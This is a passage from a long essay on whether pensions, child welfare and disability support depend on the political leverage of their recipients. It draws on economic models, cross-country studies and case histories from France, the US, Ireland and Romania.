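Economists study this reason with the *overlapping-generations model*, in which each generation works when young and is retired while the next generation works. Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest with or without the social contrivance of money*, showed why individuals cannot provide for old age by trading with each other. Suppose that people live on bread, which goes stale. A young baker could feed a retired one today, but he will be dead when she is old and needs bread in return. The workers who could feed her then are not yet born, so she cannot make a deal with them. In the economist John Kay's account of Samuelson's work, someone acting alone can store bread and eat or sell it stale. Everyone could do better if each generation fed the one before it, but the baker needs some reason to expect that the next generation will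 feed her.

In *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?*, Hammond (1975) proposed that workers support the old because of an unwritten contract between generations. Under this contract, workers expect the next generation to reward them for their support, and a generation that refuses to support the old gets nothing when it grows old.

Suppose that all generations are the same size and that nobody can store anything. Each worker may give 10 units of her income to a retired person. Retired people have so little that a unit is worth three times as much to a person in old age as it was when she was working. Workers support only those who paid in their turn. A worker who pays loses 10 now, and if the scheme still exists when she retires, she receives 10 units that are worth 30 to her. Let *p* be the chance that the scheme survives until then. Paying is worthwhile if

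30*p* > 10, or *p* > 1/3

A worker with a one-half chance of surviving to old age gives up 10 for an expected benefit worth 15, so contributing makes sense for her even if she doesn't care about old people and they can't put pressure on her. If her chance is only one quarter, the expected benefit is 7.5, and she should keep her money.

The threat of punishment is also believable, because a worker saves 10 units by refusing to support someone who did not pay. In the voting models that Galasso and Profeta survey, voters approve the pension tax if all earlier voters approved it and otherwise set it at zero, so one breach ends the scheme for good. After a breach, a worker has no reason to support the old, because she would lose 10 units and still get nothing later.

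The bargain has three conditions:

- Those who pay must later become recipients. A migrant who expects to leave the country and lose her entitlement gains nothing by paying, and neither would an AI workforce that never grew old.
- Later workers must be able to see who paid. This is easy when a whole generation votes on a tax, because the tax rate is public and a worker cannot avoid the tax on her own. It would be much harder if each person made private gifts.
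- Nobody can know of a last generation. Suppose everyone knows that the fifth generation will be the last. Its workers will have nobody to support them, so they refuse to pay. The fourth generation foresees this and refuses too, since its payment will bring no pension. The third then has no reason to pay, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. A scheme that could have served four generations never starts.

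Real schemes can survive an uncertain end. Kay accepts that the world will end one day and the last workers will have paid for nothing, but he thinks this does not matter in the meantime. In the example, workers will pay even if they think the scheme has only a 40% chance of surviving until they retire.

### Smaller generations, savings and sunk costs

A worker's pension also depends on the size of the next generation. Each worker gives 10 units, and a unit is always worth three times as much in old age. If two workers support each retired person, the pension is 20 units, worth 60. If two retired people share one worker, each gets 5 units, worth 15. The table shows how likely a worker must think it is that the scheme will survive before paying is worth her while, given the ratio of workers to retired people she expects when she retires.

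| Workers per retired person | Pension in units | Worth in old age | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 11% |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 17% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 1/2 | 5 | 15 | 67% |
| 1/3 | 3.3 | 10 | 100% |

Cooley and Soares examined this problem in a more realistic model, fitted to the US economy. People live for four periods and work in the first three. The first voters choose a rule that ties pensions to the sizes of the generations, and later voters can only keep the rule or abolish the scheme. With actual US population growth since the Second World War, the scheme collapsed. It survived if the working generations could abolish it only after paying what they owed to people already retired. In this model, self-interest is enough to start a pension scheme, but a legal obligation may be needed to keep it going when a large generation is about to retire.

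A similar obstacle may be part of the reason the real US scheme has survived so far. Campbell (2012), following the political scientist Paul Pierson, calls it the "double payment" problem. Today's payroll taxes pay for today's pensions, so workers can't put that money into accounts of their own. A generation that switched to private accounts would have to pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own, unless it broke the promise to its parents, who would still be alive and voting.

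The simple example also leaves out saving. If a worker could safely store 10 units that would be worth 30 in old age, a pension that might never come would be a worse choice. With constant wages, a pay-as-you-go scheme gives an average worker a lifetime return equal to the rate of population growth. Investments usually earn more, so a selfish worker considering her whole life from the start would often prefer to save.

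But voters do not all decide at the start of their lives. The economist Edgar Browning pointed out in 1975 that middle-aged voters have already paid much of their share and cannot get it back. If there are equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, and the young and middle-aged each pay one unit of tax, each old person receives two units. A young worker will pay two units over her career and get two back, for a return of zero. A middle-aged worker has one payment left and will get two units for it. Together, the middle-aged and the old can outvote the young by two to one. Vincenzo Galasso later calculated the return on remaining payments for the median voter, aged about 44, at several US presidential elections. Social Security almost always offered this voter a better return than other investments.

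Concern for parents can add more supporters. Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Social Security* explains why pensions win votes even though fewer people receive them than pay for them. In its model, voters care about their parents, but only weakly. Suppose there is one retired person for each worker, average income is 100 and the pension tax is 10%, so every pension is 10 units. A worker who earns 50 pays 5. If she values a unit for her mother at 0.6 of a unit for herself, she will not give her mother 5 units privately, because she values that gift at only 3. But she will vote for the tax, because she pays 5 and her mother receives 10, which she values at 6. A worker on average income with the same concern for her mother pays 10 for the same pension and votes against the tax.

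These models explain how a scheme can last once people expect it to last, but they are much less useful for explaining its size. Galasso and Profeta note that many different tax rates can survive under the same kind of unwritten contract, and critics object that such a theory rules out very little. If everyone expected the next generation to pay nothing, paying nothing would also be sensible. The insurance motive therefore depends on a norm that each person can follow for selfish reasons, but only if she believes others will follow it too.

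Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2007) show that pensions don't strictly need such a norm. In their model, candidates compete for the votes of everyone alive, including the old, so pensions arise without altruism, binding promises or any threat to punish a generation that refuses to pay. This also removes the problem of the last generation, because old people can still vote in the final period. The model predicts that as a population ages, the pension tax and the share of GDP spent on pensions will rise, but each retired person will eventually get less.

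A society could therefore still pay pensions if workers did not expect to retire but old people's votes counted, or if old people lost the vote but workers expected to retire one day. To tell how much each explanation contributes, we need cases where only one of them applies.

### Pensions in autocracies

If pensions existed mainly because old people vote, autocracies should spend much less on them, since their citizens usually cannot vote the ruler out. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2004), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. They did not find the differences in income redistribution that theories of voting had led them to expect. The clear difference was that democracies were less likely to use policies that limit competition for public office.

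Mulligan and colleagues also find that democracy has little effect on the size of pension budgets or on how governments divide them. If anything, democracies spend slightly less of their GDP on pensions than autocracies with similar economies and populations, and their pension budgets grow a little more slowly. This is good evidence that a country can have large pensions without competitive elections. It is weaker evidence that votes do not matter where people have them, because elections in one country and fear of unrest in another could lead to similar budgets. National totals also do not show who receives the money. In Brazil, voting machines did not make state governments spend more overall, but more of the money went to health care for poorer people.

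*The Autocratic Welfare State* (Knutsen and Rasmussen, 2017) examines who receives pensions, using data from 140 countries going back to the 1880s. It finds that autocracies are no less likely than democracies to have an old-age pension scheme, but their schemes cover fewer people. It also finds that pension schemes make an autocratic regime less likely to fall. Some of this link could run the other way, because a ruler who already expected to last might be more willing to start a scheme.

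One explanation for autocrats' pension schemes is that they help a ruler keep the supporters he needs. An autocrat who depends on army officers can promise to reward them later, but they have reason to doubt him, because he will no longer need them once they retire. A pension scheme makes the promise more believable because it gives them a legal claim, and because breaking it would anger many supporters at once, including those still in service. The ruler pays retired officers so that serving officers will trust him, so the pensions do not show that he looks after people he has no need of.

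The first pension laws fit this explanation. In her dissertation, *The authoritarian welfare state and the historical emergence of old-age pensions*, Grünewald finds that democracies' first schemes covered a larger share of people, while those of non-democracies paid more generous benefits. Paying generous benefits to a few people makes sense if the aim is to keep particular groups loyal, and is close to what selectorate theory predicts for a leader with a small coalition. A government that needs votes from a broad electorate has more reason to cover many people.

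Autocracies therefore seem to grant pensions mainly in response to the leverage of people who could desert the ruler or disrupt the state, such as soldiers, officials and organised workers. This leverage can come from their labour and from their ability to withdraw obedience. People outside these groups are less likely to get a pension, but some do. China, for example, opened a new pension scheme to rural residents in 2009, although most of them receive only a small fraction of what retired officials get. This gap fits the marginal version of the dependence thesis. The rural pension is only weak evidence against the strict version, because rural people can protest and their working children are useful to the state.

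### France's suspended pension reform

In 2023 French President Emmanuel Macron's government moved to raise the minimum pension age from 62 to 64. Unions organised strikes, and more than a million people marched against the change. The government passed it anyway, using a constitutional power that let it avoid a final vote in the National Assembly. Disrupting the country did not give the protesters enough leverage to stop the pension cut.

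After an early election in 2024, no party or alliance had a majority in the Assembly. In October 2025 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu needed the Socialists, who had a few dozen deputies, not to join the other opposition parties in voting him out. In return, they demanded that he suspend the reform, which months of marches had not stopped. He agreed to suspend it until after the 2027 presidential election. Two days later a no-confidence motion received 271 of the 289 votes it needed. Parliament passed the suspension into law that December.

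The higher pension age did not affect anyone who had already retired, and in 2023 opinion polls, pensioners were less hostile to it than people of working age. If only old people's votes mattered, this would have been one of the easiest pension cuts to make. The opposition makes more sense as workers protecting their own old age, especially those close to 62, who had paid in for decades and did not want to wait longer for their pensions.

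Pensioners had leverage in the same dispute. Lecornu's government also proposed to freeze existing pensions in 2026 rather than raise them with prices, but parliament removed the freeze. Workers and pensioners each blocked the cut that would have hurt them, through deputies whose votes the government needed.

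## Child welfare: relatives who vote, and children without them

Workers may support pensions because they expect to grow old, but no adult expects to be a child again. The usual explanation for schools, vaccinations and child benefits is that parents vote partly in their children's interest. Suppose a clinic would cost each taxpayer $20 and be worth $50 to each child. A father who values a dollar for his daughter as much as 60 cents for himself values the clinic at $30 and votes for it, while his childless neighbour votes against it. With enough such fathers, politicians have a reason to build the clinic even though the daughter can do nothing for politicians herself. She has indirect leverage, which depends on how many of her relatives vote and how much they care about her.

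If this is right, we would expect children to gain when adults who care more about them get the vote, and to lose when parents become a smaller share of voters. We would also expect children with no relatives to do badly in state care, and governments to be slow to protect children from their own parents, because the parents can vote.

### When mothers got the vote

American women won the vote state by state from 1869, until a constitutional amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller used the different dates to estimate how women's votes affected children. He compared the change in each state after its suffrage law with the change over the same years in states that acted earlier or later. This controls for lasting differences between states and for anything that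 affected them all at once, such as the spread of the germ theory of disease.

Miller found that local spending on public health rose by roughly 35% within about a year of a suffrage law. Cities spent much of the money on door-to-door campaigns to teach hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The fall came entirely from infectious childhood diseases that better hygiene helps prevent. If rising prosperity had caused both women's suffrage and better child survival, other causes of death should probably have fallen too. The speed of the change also makes slowly growing respect for women and children a less likely explanation.

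The campaign began before most American women could vote. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a history of American health policy, dates the national association against infant mortality to 1909 and the federal Children's Bureau to 1912. The bureau's research supported calls for federal funding of local programmes to educate mothers, which Congress provided in 1921 through the Sheppard–Towner Act. Senator William Kenyon, who backed the act, said that his colleagues would have killed it if they could have voted in secret. By the end of the decade politicians had learned that women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the funding lapse in 1929. Reformers who cared about infants had designed the programme, but politicians' fear of women voters seems to have been necessary for Congress to fund it.

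Miller's results don't show whether women were voting for their own children or for children in general, since a woman with no children could also want a clinic. White schools gained much more than Black schools after 1920, which suggests that many of the benefits went to children in the voters' own communities.

Women in office may also bring their own priorities. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, followed 3,167 Brazilian municipalities from 2000 to 2015. Deaths among children under five fell where voters elected a female mayor, and also where women's share of state and federal legislators rose to 20% or more. This is weaker evidence than Miller's, because voters who elect a woman may already have begun to care more about child health.

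### Legislators with daughters

Politicians' affection for their own children might affect how they vote on laws for everyone else. Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, tested this on members of the US Congress. Parents have little control over a child's sex, so legislators with the same number of children but different numbers of daughters should otherwise be much alike. Washington found that each daughter made a legislator more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights.

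The effect of daughters on how House members voted looked large. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote* reports how the National Organization for Women, a feminist campaign group, scored members with two children out of 100. Those with one daughter scored nine points higher than those with two sons, and those with two daughters scored 18 points higher still. If this were right, girls with no leverage would have changed how Congress voted because their fathers cared about them.

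The finding has not held up well. Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (*Family Ties?*, 2019) studied later congresses and found that the effect had faded, possibly because legislators now follow their parties more closely. Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (*Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, 2023) tested that explanation by adding eight congresses before the four that Washington had studied and eight after. If party loyalty had hidden the effect, the effect should have appeared in the earlier congresses, when the parties were less divided. It did not, and over the whole period having daughters made no difference to how legislators voted on women's issues.

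Research on ordinary parents is mixed at best. Government Executive's *Having a Daughter Won't Make You Vote Democratic (or Republican)* (2014) describes a study by Dalton and Lee that found no effect of daughters on parents' political ideology in 36 countries, though it did not rule out effects on single issues. The studies compare parents of girls with parents of boys, so they don't show that politicians are indifferent to children. But they give little reason to expect that children are safe because the people in power have children of their own.

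### Children and old people compete for money

Parents' votes should matter less as parents become a smaller part of the electorate. The United States went through this change after 1960. The number of children under 15 fell by about 7% between 1960 and 1982, while the number of people aged 65 and over rose by 54% between 1960 and 1980. With fewer children sharing school funds and more old people sharing pension funds, one might expect children to do better and old people to do worse.

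Preston (1984), in *Children and the Elderly*, found the reverse. The table shows the official US poverty rate, which counts cash income before tax. The figures for 1970 come from Albert Shanker Institute (1985), which quotes Preston, and those for 2024 from the UC Davis Center for Poverty and Inequality Research's *How is poverty status related to age?*

| Year | Children in poverty | Older people in poverty |
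|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 16% (under 14) | 24% |
| 1982 | about 23% (under 14) | 14.6% |
| 2024 | 14.3% (under 18) | 9.9% |

Preston's explanation was largely political. Three groups have a selfish reason to support benefits for the old: old people themselves, working-age people who might otherwise have to support their parents, and workers who expect to grow old. Only parents have such a reason to support benefits for children. The share of American adults living with a child under 18 fell from 59% in 1900 to 41% in 1980. Parents of young children also voted less. In the November 1982 election, 38.1% of family householders whose children were all under six voted, compared with 60.5% of those with no children at home.

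Older people's turnout had moved the other way. In 1966 people over 65 voted at a lower rate than any age group between 35 and 64, but by 1982 those aged 65 to 74 had the highest turnout of any group. Grandparents did not necessarily vote as parents would. In a 1983 poll, people under 50 were evenly divided on paying more tax for local schools, while those aged 50 and over opposed it by 62% to 28%.

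The spending figures fit this explanation less well. Preston cites a calculation that governments spent three times as much on each old person as on each child in both 1960 and 1979. Old people's turnout and share of the vote both grew over that period, so if votes determined how the money was divided, the ratio should have grown too. School budgets don't fit well either. Between 1972 and 1983, enrolment fell by more than a tenth, but spending per pupil rose by 22.5% after inflation. Preston argues that teaching got worse anyway, but voters had kept funding schools.

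The sharpest cuts came after 1979 and fell on poor children. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families, reached 72 children for every 100 in poverty in 1979 and only 52 in 1982. Meanwhile, Congress rejected President Reagan's proposals for large cuts to Social Security. This fits the marginal version of the dependence thesis quite well, since middle-class parents use public schools but rarely need cash aid. Changes in the family also hurt children, independently of policy. Preston attributes 44% of the rise in the child poverty rate between 1970 and 1982 to the growing share of children living with single mothers.

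He also does not treat voters as purely selfish. He suggests that contraception made having children look like a private choice that parents should pay for, and that white voters identified less with children as more of them came from minorities. Both explanations depend on who the public thinks deserves help rather than on who can put pressure on the government.

### Child poverty since 2021

Recent figures make the advantage of the old less clear. The US government also publishes a supplemental poverty measure, which adds non-cash benefits to income and subtracts taxes and medical expenses. On this measure, 15.4% of people aged 65 and over were poor in 2025, after five straight years of increases, according to WSKG's *The economic squeeze is pushing up poverty rates for older adults* (2026). The rate for the whole population was 13.1%, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Family income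 rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026).

Old people's measured poverty rate depends heavily on how medical care is counted. Preston reported that their 1982 rate fell from 14.6% to 3.5% when statisticians counted medical and other non-cash benefits as income at their market value. The supplemental poverty measure subtracts what people pay for care, which makes old people look poorer. Their votes have protected a large pension and public health insurance but have not kept down rents and medical bills.

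Child benefits have been much less secure. In 2021 Congress sent families pandemic relief and expanded the child tax credit, which reached most American children. Child poverty on the supplemental measure fell by more than half between 2019 and 2021, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021*. The expanded credit lapsed after a year. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *New Child Poverty Data Reinforce the Powerful Impact of Economic Policies* (2021, updated September 2026) reports that by 2025 the rate was nearly three times its 2021 low. The Census Bureau (2026) has announced corrections to its supplemental figures for 2019 to 2024, but they are unlikely to change a difference this large.

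If parents' votes gave children strong leverage, Congress should have found it hard to drop such a broad and effective benefit. But it was easier to drop than a pension. Congress had written an end date into the law, so the benefit would expire unless Congress renewed it. Parents had not spent decades paying into it and did not think the government owed them the money. The poorest parents, who gained most, are among the people least likely to vote.

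The government still does a lot for children. Public programmes kept 7.5 million of them out of poverty in 2025, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation, while Social Security kept nearly 29 million people of all ages out of poverty. The Urban Institute, which tracks this spending, has put children's share of the federal budget at roughly a tenth in recent years. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve old people, take more than a third. The federal figures exaggerate the gap between spending on children and on old people, because states and local governments pay for most schooling.

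Children whose parents have less political influence remain the most vulnerable to poverty. In 2025, 22.6% of Black children and 7.7% of white children were poor under the Supplemental Poverty Measure. Congress cut food assistance that year, and Chatlani reports in *Census data* that 1.2 million fewer children received it in July 2026 than a year earlier.

### Child labour laws and schools

Parents' votes do not always favour their children. In *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005), the economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti attribute support for child labour laws to the interests of adult workers. Children who work in factories hold down the wages of the unskilled adults they compete with, so these adults gain from a ban, though they also lose whatever their own children were earning.

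Suppose an adult earns 100 a month and a working child earns 20, and that a ban on child labor would raise adult wages by 15. A worker with no children in the factory gains 15, a worker with one child there loses 5, and a worker with three loses 45. If most families rely on children's wages, most parents will oppose the ban. Once a ban is in place, parents tend to have fewer children and keep them in school, so they have no children's wages to lose and good reason to defend the ban. Two similar countries can therefore remain different for a long time, one with a ban and one without.

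In this model, a country moves towards banning child labour when new technology raises skilled workers' pay. Parents then have fewer children and give them more schooling, so fewer families would lose from a ban. Children benefit because adults with leverage want less competition from child workers. The model fits trade unions' long support for child labour laws. It leaves out the campaigners who neither worked in mills nor owned them, and who helped to win Britain's Factory Act of 1833.

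Employers may have had their own reasons to want children in school. In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that factory owners came to support public education because new machines were more profitable with skilled workers. A single owner had little reason to pay for schools, because the pupils might go to work for a competitor, but owners as a group could do better by supporting a tax that made everyone pay. Consistent with this argument, Galor and Moav found that British members of parliament were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary schooling, if they represented areas whose industries used more skilled labour. Those areas may also have differed in other ways.

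Child welfare fits the dependence thesis better than it first seems to, because employers and governments will later depend on today's pupils. But an employer's need for skilled workers doesn't explain why anyone would protect a working child from a violent father, particularly if the father votes.

### Protection from parents and guardians

In late 1873 Etta Wheeler, a church worker in New York, heard from neighbours about a girl named Mary Ellen Wilson, whose guardian beat her and kept her locked indoors. Wheeler asked the police and several charities for help. Assault was illegal, but no organisation was responsible for enforcing the law inside a home, and the charities did not think they had the right to take the child. Wheeler then went to Henry Bergh, who had founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1866.

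Bergh's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, used an existing law about people held illegally to persuade a judge to order the girl's removal in April 1874. Bergh did not argue, as a popular version of the story has it, that the child was an animal and so deserved an animal's protection. Mary Ellen, who was about ten, told the court that her guardian whipped her almost every day and had cut her with scissors. A jury convicted the guardian, Mary Connolly, of assault, and she was sent to prison for a year. That December, Bergh, Gerry and others founded the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, usually regarded as the first organisation of its kind. By the early 1920s there were about 300 such societies in the United States.

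Mary Ellen did not live with her parents. The city's charities department had placed her with the household when she was a small child and had rarely checked on her since. But the new societies soon took on cruelty by parents too, which is hard to explain by parents' votes. Fathers could vote in 1874, and many did not want strangers to inspect their homes. In Britain, Lord Shaftesbury had spent decades campaigning for factory laws, but in 1871 he declined to propose a law against cruelty by parents because he thought the matter too private for legislation. In 1889 Parliament passed such a law, 67 years after its first law against cruelty to cattle. Cattle had no leverage over Parliament, so the early campaigns for animals and children look more like the work of people with strong moral beliefs than a response to leverage.

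Many reformers were also motivated by fear that neglected children would become criminals, which gave those children a little leverage through the trouble they might cause. The societies also concentrated on poor and immigrant families, whose parents could do little to resist, and took some children mainly because their families were poor. But fear of future criminals doesn't explain Wheeler's behaviour very well. She pursued the case for months on behalf of a girl who was not related to her, could not reward her and was unlikely to threaten anyone.

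### Children in Irish institutions

Ireland sent thousands of children to industrial schools, most of them run by Catholic religious orders. Most of the children were not orphans. Courts often sent them because their families were poor, and their parents had little means of getting them back. The Commission to Inquire into Child Abuse, chaired by the judge Seán Ryan, reported in 2009 after hearing from more than a thousand former residents of schools and other institutions. It found that physical and emotional abuse and neglect were features of the schools, that children were often hungry, and that sexual abuse was endemic in the boys' institutions.

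The state paid the orders a grant for every child, and the children worked on farms, in workshops and in laundries. The schools therefore needed the children for money and labour. As with enslaved workers, this gave the children no leverage, because they could not leave and the grant did not depend on how they were treated.

Ignorance explains only part of the failure, because some of the Department of Education's inspectors did report bad conditions. The commission found that the department was too deferential to the religious orders to use its powers and did not properly investigate complaints, including those from parents. Poor parents had votes but too little influence to protect their children from institutions that most of the country trusted. Respect for the church may have harmed the children as much as their lack of leverage did.

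An official inquiry in 1970 recommended closing Ireland's industrial schools, after the number of children in them had been falling for years. Wider public anger came later. In 1999 the broadcaster RTÉ showed *States of Fear*, a documentary series by Mary Raftery, and the prime minister apologised to the victims that May. A compensation scheme later paid more than 15,000 people. By 1999 the victims were adults who could vote, organise and sue, so conscience was not the only reason for the apology. But they were a small part of the electorate, and much of the pressure came from people who had never been in an industrial school and stood to gain nothing.

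### Children in Romanian institutions

In 1966 Romania's communist government banned most abortions because it wanted a larger workforce. Many families could not afford the children they then had, and officials encouraged them to leave these children to the state. When the regime fell in December 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in institutions. As in Ireland, the government wanted something from the children later but did not look after them well enough to get it. If it expected to depend on them as workers, it should at least have fed them, kept them healthy and taught them to speak.

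The Bucharest Early Intervention Project measured how such places affected young children. Beginning in 2000, the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied 136 children, aged about six months to two and a half years, living in the city's institutions. They randomly assigned half to foster families, whom the project recruited and paid, and left the others in the usual care. They also followed children who had always lived with their own families.

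At four and a half, the average IQ was about 73 among the children left in the usual care, 81 among those assigned to foster care and 109 among those who had always lived at home. Only the first two groups were assigned at random, and the children who had always lived at home may also have had healthier mothers or other advantages from birth. The eight-point gap between the first two groups is therefore the best evidence of what foster care achieved. It probably understates the benefit, because the usual-care average includes some children who later moved to families. Children who joined a foster family before the age of two tended to recover best.

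The experiment helps with a problem in testing the dependence thesis, though it was not designed to explain why the state neglected these children. Children without parents may do badly because no one votes for them or because no one holds them, talks to them and notices when they are ill. The children in foster care gained a family without gaining any political leverage, and their development improved. So the loss of a parent's care, rather than a parent's vote, explains at least part of the difference between orphans and other children.

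### Why neglect ended

The Irish and Romanian cases support the marginal version of the thesis. Children with no effective relatives were treated much worse than other children, and officials faced few consequences for neglecting them. The cases also show that the baseline can be terribly low. They do not establish the strict version, because both states went on paying for these children's food and shelter for years. They also do not show that a lack of leverage alone caused the neglect, since secrecy, deference to the church and the Romanian regime's belief that the state could replace parents all made it easier.

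Television coverage brought considerable change to Romania's orphanages even though it gave the children no vote, which suggests that institutions don't respond only to leverage held by the people they serve. Foreign broadcasters filmed the orphanages in 1990, and money, volunteers and offers of adoption followed. The European Union later made reform of child care a condition of Romania's membership. In 2004 Romania passed a law against placing children under two in institutions, except for those with severe disabilities, and it joined the EU in 2007.

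Most of the foreigners who demanded reform had no relatives in the orphanages and could expect no benefit from them. Altruism, or a norm against letting children suffer, best explains why they cared. The Romanian government had a more practical reason to act, since it wanted to join the EU. The children were safer because people who cared about them had power over a government that had not cared enough. Without that pressure, reform might still have come, but probably more slowly.

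Public exposure and law can also raise the minimum standard of care, even when the children have no more to offer. In England the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, put the average cost of a place in a residential children's home at about £318,000 a year in 2023–24, far more than most of these children will ever pay in tax. The price partly reflects a shortage of places and the profits of private companies, so it is a poor measure of the quality of care. But local councils pay it because the law requires them to house these children, many of whom have no relative who can put pressure on officials. Children in care in England today have hardly more leverage than those in Ireland had in the 1950s, yet the state spends vastly more on them.

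## Disability support: insurance, families and protest

The insurance motive applies to disability benefits as well as pensions, because any adult voter could have a stroke and never work again. Support for people with severe intellectual disability from birth is harder to explain. They will never do paid work or organise a campaign, and very few will ever vote. No adult voter expects to acquire their condition, because it always begins before adulthood. They are therefore a better test of the strict version of the dependence thesis than pensioners or most children.

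### Workers who paid in and people who never could

The American benefit system treats the two groups differently. *Equality of Opportunity*, an official history of US disability law (Young 1997), describes how Congress added payments to Social Security in the 1950s for working-age people who could no longer do any "substantial gainful activity". Workers qualify by paying in, and the benefit now averages roughly $1,600 a month. Someone who has never worked usually relies on Supplemental Security Income, which pays at most $994 a month in federal money in 2026 and generally stops if she has more than $2,000 in savings. If she became disabled before age 22, she can also draw on the Social Security record of a parent who has retired or died. The better benefit therefore goes to people who paid in, or whose parents did, as we would expect from the insurance motive.

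But cash is a small part of what people with severe intellectual disability receive. A place in residential care often costs more than $100,000 a year. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for most of it, although the residents have not paid in and never will.

Voters might be insuring themselves against having a disabled child. If 4 in every 1,000 children have a severe intellectual disability and a lifetime of support costs $5 million, a couple planning two children has about a 0.8% chance of needing that support, for an expected cost of $40,000. They therefore have a selfish reason to vote for a public scheme that costs them less than that. Couples who don't plan to have more children lack this reason, though they may worry about grandchildren. Most voters in rich countries are past the age of having children, so insurance could explain some of the support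 for these services but probably not a majority.

### Parents who went to court

Parents are the most obvious source of indirect leverage for people with intellectual disabilities. In Pennsylvania they had tried for decades to get their children into school, with little success. Thomas Gilhool was the lead lawyer for the Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children (PARC), a parents' organisation whose name uses the term of the time. In *The Uses of Litigation*, he estimates that the state had 50,000 children with intellectual disabilities in school and another 20,000 to 25,000 out of it. Schools could exclude any child they considered "uneducable and untrainable", or postpone admission until a child reached a mental age of five. Some children would never reach it. Under the old definition of IQ, a girl with an IQ of 30 had a mental age of 30% of her real age, which would be four and a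 half at 15, and testers assumed that mental age stopped rising in the mid-teens.

PARC ran its own classes for 23 years while the legislature and the state's governors failed to act. The parents could vote throughout, but they were a small minority in a state of nearly 12 million people, and their children's schooling was unlikely to decide an election. Relatives' votes seem to protect a group much better when most families have a member in it, as with ordinary schoolchildren.

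The decision to sue came out of an investigation of Pennhurst, a large state institution. According to the State of Minnesota's *The Threads that Came Together in the Pennhurst Case*, people were entering Pennhurst in their teens, often because no school would take them and their parents had no other help. Gunnar Dybwad, a campaigner for people with intellectual disabilities, persuaded PARC that fewer families would give their children up if it won a right to education.

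PARC and the parents of about a dozen children went to federal court in January 1971. Citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools, they argued that a state that educates some children must educate all of them. They also argued that every child could benefit. With an education, they said, 29 out of 30 people with intellectual disabilities could become self-sufficient, 25 of them in ordinary jobs and four in sheltered ones, and the thirtieth could learn to look after herself to a significant degree. After hearing four of the parents' eight expert witnesses, the state asked to settle. That October the court ordered the state to provide free education to everyone with an intellectual disability between the ages of six and 21, starting by September 1972.

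The 29 might one day pay taxes. The thirtieth child could only lower the state's bill for her care, yet the order gave her the same right as the others. The parents had leverage because they could sue, even though the judges did not need their votes. Affection for particular children led them to bring the case, but they sued on behalf of every excluded child in the state, so the order also covered children whose parents had died or had never heard of PARC.

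Congress wrote much of the settlement into national law in the Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975. According to Scotch (1989), in *Politics and Policy in the History of the Disability Rights Movement*, parents and the professionals who provided services did more to promote that law than organisations run by disabled people did. Teachers and therapists can give a group indirect leverage that has little to do with family, because their jobs depend on the services the group receives.

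### A civil rights clause that few people noticed

In 1972 Senator Hubert Humphrey and Representative Charles Vanik tried to add disability to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination. They failed, partly because supporters of Black civil rights feared the change would weaken the act. A year later Congress passed a similar protection almost without discussion. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 barred any programme that received federal money from discriminating against disabled people who were otherwise qualified for it.

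Scotch credits Section 504 and the provisions around it to several liberal senators led by Harrison Williams. Young attributes Section 504 to congressional staff, who added it late, without a hearing, and finds that no member of Congress mentioned it in the floor debate. President Nixon vetoed two versions of the bill over its cost but never objected to Section 504. Scotch and Young agree that the disability movement had little to do with it. Groups such as Disabled in Action, a protest organisation founded in 1970, were focused on getting more benefits for more people.

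The staff who wrote Section 504 probably acted out of conviction and a practical worry. They feared that the government would train disabled people for jobs and that employers would then refuse to hire them. But they met almost no resistance, because the clause came with no budget and the organisations that would have to pay for ramps and lifts had not noticed it.

Resistance began when officials had to write the detailed rules. Three administrations delayed them, even after a court ordered the Department of Health, Education and Welfare to issue them in July 1976. Jimmy Carter had promised disabled voters he would sign the rules, but once he was president his health secretary, Joseph Califano, worried about the cost and wanted to review them first. In April 1977 disabled protesters occupied the department's offices in several cities. The Washington sit-in ended after a day. In San Francisco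 more than 100 people stayed for over three weeks, even though officials cut off their telephones and at first tried to keep food out. Staying was dangerous for those who depended on medication, catheters or personal attendants. Local grocers and the Black Panthers, a Black political organisation, brought the protesters food, and California's governor intervened for them. Califano signed the rules unchanged on 28 April.

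Young thinks Califano would have had to sign something eventually, and that the protests mattered because they made it very hard for him to weaken the rules first. If so, moral conviction and a court order had already secured some protection, and the protesters' leverage made it stronger and brought it sooner.

The protesters' leverage was also unusual because it depended on other people's belief that disabled people deserve decent treatment. The government did not need their labour, and police could have emptied the building in an hour, but the public would have watched on television as officers carried people out of their wheelchairs. Scotch notes that earlier demonstrations had won sympathy partly because the demonstrators used wheelchairs and canes. People with severe intellectual disabilities could not have organised such a protest, but they benefited from it because the rules covered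 public schooling as well as buildings and transport.

### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Section 504 applied only where there was federal money. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) extended similar protection to private employers, shops, restaurants and transport companies, many of which lobbied against the law because of its cost.

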